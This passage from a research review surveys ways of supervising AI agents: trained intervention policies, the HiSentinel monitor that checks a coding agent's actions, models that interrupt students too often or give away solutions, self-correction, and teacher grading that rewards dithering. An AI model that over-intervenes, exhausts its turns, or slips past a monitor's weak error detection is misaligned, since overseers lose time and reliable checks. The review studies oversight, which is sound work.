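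A rule that knew the right item issued the corrections in place of a person. Two people checked its decisions about when to intervene on 60 episodes and agreed closely with it (kappa 0.90 and 0.93), though one was the paper's first author. The rule's corrections were always right, but real supervisors will sometimes make mistakes.

The researchers measured success by the supervisor's workload, a more direct measure of human cost than task scores:

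B = (W + 2I) / N

N is the number of episodes, W is the number the supervisor watched, and I is the number of interventions. If she watches 61 of 200 episodes and intervenes in 10, the workload is (61 + 20)/200, or about 0.41.

The researchers trained each model to copy the corrections and its own replies from episodes that needed no correction. To pass, a model had to cut both its interventions and its workload by at least half, while losing no more than 10 of about 100 justified questions and no more than 5 points on a general test. A second version trained only the layers where the researchers had located the decision to ask. The table shows how many repetitions passed.

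| Model | Copying, all layers | Copying, selected layers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Phi-4 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |

Ordinary copying was safer for most models, passing 9 of 13 times compared with 4 for the restricted version. But on Qwen it did damage that measuring only the original error would not have revealed. The workload fell by 78–86%, while the number of justified questions fell by 11 to 14. The model also began to repeat questions the user had already answered, in 9 to 15 of every 100 episodes. The restricted version failed more severely on Gemma, which stopped asking questions altogether.

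Zavattari and colleagues tried to use measurements of a model's internal workings to predict which version would suit it. They wrote down two rules in advance, and both failed on new models. Developers therefore have to test for side effects after training. Apollo's supervisors corrected a similarly one-sided fault, Claude's impatience. A student that learns to wait for its training jobs should also face jobs worth stopping, to check that it hasn't learned to wait for everything.

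Some errors may be fixable in the agent's software, without paying for training data. In an earlier test, three models repeated questions that had already been answered in 45–67% of episodes, because the agent program didn't show the model its own previous question. When the researchers included that question, the repetition disappeared in both models they retested.

Telling Qwen in its instructions not to ask unnecessary questions raised the number of interventions in all three repetitions, for example from 67 to 80 in 200 episodes. Written advice before a run therefore can't always replace corrections. However, a test of one sentence on a small model is weak evidence of how Claude would have used a page of practical tips in Apollo.

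### Comparing the gains

The table lists the main results. Where a program supplied the corrections, the last column is blank.

| Study | Result | Compared with | Human time or input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ishmam and Marino, collecting runs | 98.6% successful, up from 60–70% | Uncorrected plans | 27 seconds per goal |
| Ishmam and Marino, trained Qwen3 4B | 37.7% of tasks, up from 20.4% | The untrained model | 27 seconds per goal |
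| He and colleagues | Score 141% higher | The model before training | 312 recordings |
| *ROVE*, whiteboard | 80.0% success, up from 45.0% | The start of the three rounds | 25.5% of the time in guided runs |
| *ROVE*, toaster | 86.7% success, up from 56.7% | The start of the three rounds | 4.5% of the time in guided runs |
| *ROVE*, copying every takeover | Worse on both tasks | Training on demonstrations only | The same takeovers |
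| Lin and colleagues, HIL-SERL | 83.7% success, 6 points lower | Mostly automatic help | 54% intervention rate |
| Gao and colleagues | Driving score 89.7, up from 84.8 | The model before training | |
| Zavattari and colleagues, copying on Qwen | Workload 78–86% lower, fewer justified questions | The model before training | |

An average of these gains would have no clear meaning, partly because a percentage gain depends so much on the starting score. Ishmam and Marino's Qwen agent gained 17 points, or 85% of its initial score. Their Llama agent gained 26 points from a starting score of 0.7%, a relative gain of about 3,800%. A few results like that would determine the average.

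The comparisons also measure different things. Only the first row compares the same work with and without human help, and it measures the success of the teacher's runs, not the skill of the trained student. The gains over an untrained model include what the student learned from GPT-5 or Claude. In the driving study, the whole gain came from a program with perfect information about the simulated road.

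The human work varies just as much across the studies. Spending 27 seconds on a plan, recording a demonstration and controlling a robot remotely for a quarter of its working time are different kinds of work that require different skills. Dividing each gain by the hours spent would make the studies easier to compare, but ROVE, for instance, reports the share of each run under human control and not the total hours.

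## Handing the supervision to models

In several of the experiments so far, a stronger model or a program did the supervisor's work, usually because people would have been too slow or expensive. A supervisor has to notice that a run has drifted, write a correction, and judge whether the finished result is worth keeping. A model may do one of these jobs well and another badly.

How far a model can replace the engineer also depends on what she contributes. Correcting the template takes skill, but she does it using documentation that anyone can read, so a stronger model could make the same correction. She also has knowledge that nobody else has, such as what kind of puzzles her customers will upload, that one of the eight processors overheats, or which of two equally accurate models she would rather maintain. Even a very capable model can't work this out if nobody has written it down.

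### A sentinel that reads each action first

In *Failure as a Process*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged fewer than one failure in ten before lock-in. *Learning When and How to Intervene* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, September 2026) describes HiSentinel, a small model trained to supervise a coding agent. HiSentinel reads each action the agent proposes before it runs, then allows it, holds it back and explains what is wrong (a redirect), or stops the run until a person supplies information, permission or a preference (a hard pause).

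The training data are 6,923 decision points from recorded software runs, about a third of them from real developers' sessions with coding agents. The researchers used 5,680 for training and kept the rest for testing. The method has four steps:

1. GPT-5.5 labels each decision point. It can see the rest of the recorded run, and it judges whether stepping in would have made success more likely than leaving the agent alone. Human reviewers checked 2,252 proposed interventions and rejected 570, often because the agent could recover or was already fixing the problem.
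2. A teacher model with 30 billion parameters reads the decision point and what happened afterwards, and estimates the probability that an intervention was justified.
3. A student with 0.6 or 1.7 billion parameters reads only the task, the history and the proposed action. It learns from the labels and from the teacher's probabilities.
4. A separate part of the student learns to write the explanation or the question for the person.

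Leaving out a scaling factor, the student's loss at one decision point is

−log p(label) + λ × m × D

D measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's, and λ is at most 0.25. The switch m is 1 only if the teacher gives the right answer and its confidence is higher with the outcome than without it. Suppose the label is "redirect" and the teacher puts the probability of a justified intervention at 90% with the outcome and 60% without it. Then m is 1, and if the student gives 50% to a redirect and 20% to a hard pause, training pushes its 70% total for intervening towards 90%. If the outcome had lowered the teacher's confidence, the student would be trained on the label alone.

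The table shows the share of tasks solved with the larger student as sentinel. The repair tasks are a 50-task subset of SWE-bench Verified, so that benchmark's flaws apply here too.

| Agent's model | 50 repairs, alone | With sentinel | 100 tasks with missing details, alone | With sentinel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 30% | 44% | 23% | 33% |
| Devstral Small 2 | 20% | 30% | 19% | 27% |
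| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60% | 66% | 58% | 61% |

On the repairs, the sentinel interrupted the Qwen agent 242 times, or about five times per task. The researchers judged 109 of these interventions helpful, 106 neutral and 27 harmful. Eight failures became successes and one success became a failure, which raised the number of successful tasks from 15 to 22.

That gain is fragile. When the researchers changed only how the software reused earlier calculations, a few of the sentinel's decisions flipped and the agent solved 18 tasks instead of 22. A student whose teacher hadn't seen the outcomes also reached 18, so the benefit of hindsight is no larger than the difference caused by the software change. The three extra repairs for Claude could easily be due to chance.

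The sentinel didn't reduce the number of tokens used per solved task either. With the Qwen agent, that number stayed about the same, because the average run grew from 290,000 tokens to 430,000. The extra tokens would matter much less in a 30-hour run, where GPU time is the main expense.

The redirects test skill, since a good programmer with the same log could have written them. But HiSentinel has limited skill at finding errors outside its own kind of data. In failed runs from another dataset, it located the decisive error to within one step only about 16% of the time.

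### Models interrupt early

Reviewers rejected a quarter of the interventions GPT-5.5 proposed, even though it had been given the runs' outcomes. *AI Assistants Overassist* (Teo, Jain et al., July 2026), a study of tutoring, compared model and human teachers directly. The teacher watched a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, reason through a problem. The text appeared 50 characters at a time, and the teacher could interrupt once with a message.

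On 30 brain teasers, such as riddles and word puzzles, four models interrupted in 94% of cases, on average after 24% of the reasoning. The 25 people who did the same job interrupted in 74% of cases, after 74% of the reasoning. Asking models to intervene only if truly necessary produced similar behaviour.

The student would have solved six of the 30 puzzles alone, so a perfect supervisor would have stepped in on the other 24, or 80%. The last row below follows from the published rates if every puzzle counts equally.

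| Share of cases with an interruption | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| All 30 puzzles | 94% | 74% |
| The 6 that the student would have solved | 72% | 37% |
| The 24 that it would have failed | about 99% | about 83% |

The models missed almost no failures, but they interrupted most of the successes. Interrupting too often may be better than missing failures in a long run, since in the earlier example one missed drift point could do as much harm as 48 false alarms. But a false alarm can also spoil a run. Across 1,500 puzzles, mathematics problems and debugging tasks, 25.5% of the models' interruptions turned a wrong answer into a right one, and 5.4% turned a right answer into a wrong one.

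The content of the models' messages is a greater concern for training data. On the brain teasers, models revealed the full solution in 14.2% of their messages and came close in another 45.1%, compared with 5.4% and 29.7% for people. When the student later tried a related problem with the earlier help in its context, it did no better than without that help. Apollo's supervisors had instructions to give advice that would apply beyond the current task, whereas these models mostly gave advice specific to the current problem.

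The comparison tests skill at a short task where the teacher needs no private knowledge. The human teachers were online participants who each saw six puzzles, and the student was simulated, so the result doesn't show how experts would supervise a research agent. Models also became much more selective when their input included the whole attempt and whether the answer was right. They then commented on none of the six successful attempts, while people still commented on 40% of them, sometimes only to praise the student.

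### Letting a model correct itself

*InT* (Yang, Bai and colleagues, January 2026) has the model that made a mistake write the correction. After a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 fails a mathematics problem, it receives its own attempt and a reference solution, compares them step by step, marks the first error and writes one replacement step. Software then cuts the attempt off just before the error, inserts the replacement and lets the model continue.

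The researchers tested this on 334 problems that the model had failed 128 times each. They let it continue 32 times from each starting point.

| The model continues from | Correct answers | Problems solved at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Its own error | 0.07% | 29 |
| The step before the error | 0.07% | 31 |
| A correction written without the reference solution | 0.17% | 47 |
| A correction written with the reference solution | 1.56% | 80 |
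| The same, but written by a model with 30 billion parameters | 2.87% | 101 |

Going back and trying again did not help here, because the model needed a different step. Most of the improvement depended on the reference solution, which people had written for many of the problems. The model located the error and wrote a step that fitted its own attempt.

Yang and colleagues kept the corrections that led to at least one right answer, which left 1,076 problems. They then trained the model on each attempt up to the error and on the correction, but not on what followed. In a separate comparison, a model trained this way solved 202 of 235 problems at least once. Leaving the opening steps out of the training reduced this to 162, and including the continuation reduced it to 111. Lauffer and colleagues, however, got better results by masking everything the student did before a takeover. The results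 probably differ because InT's openings had passed a check against the solution, while the software agent's openings could contain any number of mistakes.

Ordinary reinforcement learning followed. These are average scores on four competition tests that the researchers kept out of training:

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 25.1 |
| Reinforcement learning | 32.0 |
| Copying the reference solutions, then reinforcement learning | 21.2 |
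| Self-corrections, then reinforcement learning | 34.9 |

The abstract's headline figure is a gain of nearly 14 points on one of these tests, IMO-AnswerBench, but almost 12 of those points came from reinforcement learning alone. The corrections added about 3 points on average across the four tests. More strikingly, the same reference solutions hurt the model's performance when it copied them but helped when it used them to correct its own work. This is good evidence that corrections work better than demonstrations, at least for a model that already reasons well in its own style.

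A research run has no such solution to compare with unless someone has already done the research. Even then, having a solution may not be enough. Wu and colleagues' hints contained the key idea of the reference solution but lowered Claude's average score.

### Acting well and grading badly

Taking over a task requires different abilities from grading someone else's steps. Zhao and Yu tested both in the same model in *Capable Teacher, Myopic Scorer* (NVIDIA, October 2026). They collected the situations in which the choices of a 4-billion-parameter student differed most from those of a 9-billion-parameter teacher, then had the teacher take over from each situation eight times.

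| Tasks | Student finished alone | Teacher's takeovers that finished | Lost situations that a takeover rescued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household (ALFWorld) | 39.9% | 44.2% | 45.2% |
| Shopping (WebShop) | 6.1% | 10.2% | 14.4% |
| Science (ScienceWorld) | 18.6% | 27.5% | 51.7% |

The teacher could often rescue a run that the student went on to fail, although most takeovers failed. The last column is higher because it counts a run as rescued if at least one of eight takeovers succeeded.

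When the same teacher graded the student's tokens, as in on-policy distillation, it gave too high a grade to steps that were sensible in themselves but delayed finishing the task, such as opening one more cupboard. The student had at most 30 turns, and after training on these grades it ran out of turns in about a third of household and science tasks and more than half of shopping tasks.

Zhao and Yu's remedy resembles HiSentinel's use of hindsight. They showed the teacher one of its successful takeovers and asked it to grade the student again. This time the teacher gave lower grades to hesitation and searching. They then trained a copy of the teacher to give these grades without seeing the takeover, and used the copy to train the student. The student's success rate rose from 65.8% to 81.9% on household tasks, from 34.6% to 55.9% on shopping and from 34.6% to 47.8% on science. The student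 also ran out of turns about half as often.

A model that supervises a research agent could easily make the same mistake. An agent can spend six hours improving training examples, with each step looking reasonable. Asking the supervising model how it would finish the task in the remaining time may reveal more than asking it whether the latest step is good. But the fix needs software that can restart a task from any point, and the researchers budgeted 19,200 takeovers for each pair of models in each environment. If each takeover required a 30-hour run using 240 GPU-hours, the total would be about 4.6 million GPU-hours.

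### Judging whether a run succeeded

Zhao and Yu also needed a way to judge results in order to choose which takeovers to learn from. They compared the environment's own score with two substitutes, a language model and a vote based on agreement among the takeovers. The table gives the students' success rates at the end of training.

| How the researchers chose the takeovers | Household | Shopping | Science |
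|---|---|---|---|
| No repair of the teacher | 65.8% | 34.6% | 34.6% |
| Agreement among takeovers | 81.9% | 63.1% | 39.5% |
| Language model as judge | 82.6% | 55.9% | 50.3% |
| The environment's score | 85.9% | 65.0% | 49.0% |

As a judge, the language model was nearly as useful as the real score on two kinds of task and clearly worse on shopping. These tasks state their goals in a sentence or two, and the judge only has to tell whether a run met them. Research results are harder to assess, and in Wu and colleagues' benchmark much of the human judgement went into the code that scores each task.

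### Learning from the outcome alone

Once people have written a reliable automatic test, developers may need no interventions. *Explore More, Drift Less* (September 2026) argues that reinforcement learning from final outcomes can suffice for long tasks if the agent makes enough attempts. Its main test is AppWorld, in which an agent writes Python code to operate simulated everyday apps over dozens of turns. Unit tests then check whether the apps ended up in the right state. An attempt earns a reward of 1 if it passes every test and 0 otherwise.

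GRPO learns from differences between attempts at the same task, so it learns nothing when all of them fail or all succeed. If each of n attempts succeeds with probability p, the chance of a mixed group is

1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ

With a 5% success rate, a group of eight attempts includes both successes and failures 34% of the time, and a group of 32 does so 81% of the time. According to the paper, the hardest tasks only needed more attempts. Earlier researchers had concluded that these tasks were harmful after using groups of eight or fewer.

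The training used 90 tasks with 32 attempts each, repeated for 90 rounds. The researchers updated the model once per round, using only fresh attempts, and added a small penalty for moving away from the original model. Qwen3-14B's success rate on ordinary test tasks rose from 22.8% to 79.5%. With more turns and a longer context at test time, it averaged 83.2%, and one run reached 86.9%. On a harder set that included unfamiliar apps, it reached 67.6%. The same approach raised a smaller model from 31.3% to 47.9% on SWE-bench Verified.

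The researchers also retrained the model with one setting changed at a time, once per change:

| Change | Effect on the AppWorld score |
|---|---|
| Two updates per round instead of one | −17.4 points |
| 8 attempts per task instead of 32 | −16.4 points |
| No penalty for moving away from the original model | −7.0 points |
| Hardest tasks removed | −6.0 points |
| Partial credit for passing some tests | −1.8 points |

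The agent learned from complete attempts, including its own recoveries, and nobody had to decide when to step in. For tasks like these, paying people to guide runs would be hard to justify without evidence that it improves on this result. The paper has no version with human guidance, so it doesn't test whether guidance would help.

The cost of exploration rises quickly with task length. The AppWorld training made 2,880 attempts per round. If each were a 30-hour run at the earlier prices, one round would cost about $1.4 million and all 90 rounds about $124 million, compared with about $940 for one usable guided trajectory. The example's unaided agent succeeds only once in 87 attempts, so even a group of 32 attempts would contain both successes and failures only 31% of the time.

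Outcome-only training is therefore a serious alternative when attempts take little time and compute, a test can check the result, and the model sometimes succeeds. Day-long research runs rarely meet all three conditions. The AppWorld tasks also come with complete instructions, so they test skill but don't depend on anything that only a user would know.

### When the missing piece is in someone's head

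HiSentinel's hard pause is the only part of these systems designed to obtain information that only the user has. The researchers removed essential facts from 100 task descriptions. A second model, given the full descriptions, played the user and was told to answer only the question it was asked. The Qwen agent solved 33 of these tasks with the sentinel and 23 without it, although some of the gain may have come from redirects rather than hard pauses.

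This shows that a small model can help an agent recognize that it needs to ask. The researchers supplied the simulated user's answers, so the result doesn't show that a model can replace the person who answers.

The sentinel was also better at recognising missing information than at finding mistakes, with F1 scores on the labelled test points of 92.9 for hard pauses and 66.3 for redirects. Some of the difference may come from the data, because many hard-pause examples were moments when a real agent had been about to ask its user something. The difference still suggests that models could handle technical errors and call the engineer for facts, permissions and preferences. She could answer many of those questions before the run starts, without interrupting it.

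Much of what Apollo's supervisors could correct came from a lack of skill, such as impatience with training jobs or the use of slow software for generating text. A stronger model could plausibly take over those corrections. It would have more trouble with taste, which may not be written down anywhere. People may not be able to state a preference until they see a result, as some of Guo and colleagues' participants found.

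In practice, people still direct the work. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Fortune (2026) notes that the company used its own metrics.

OpenAI's definition doesn't specify how often a person has to step in during a task, or whether they do so to explain a goal or to correct an error. Of the two, a better model could remove only the need to correct errors.

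OpenAI next aims to build an automated researcher by March 2028. According to Fortune, this system could set its own research questions and run experiments with less supervision. It would then choose some of the goals itself, whereas people chose them in advance in all of the experiments covered here.
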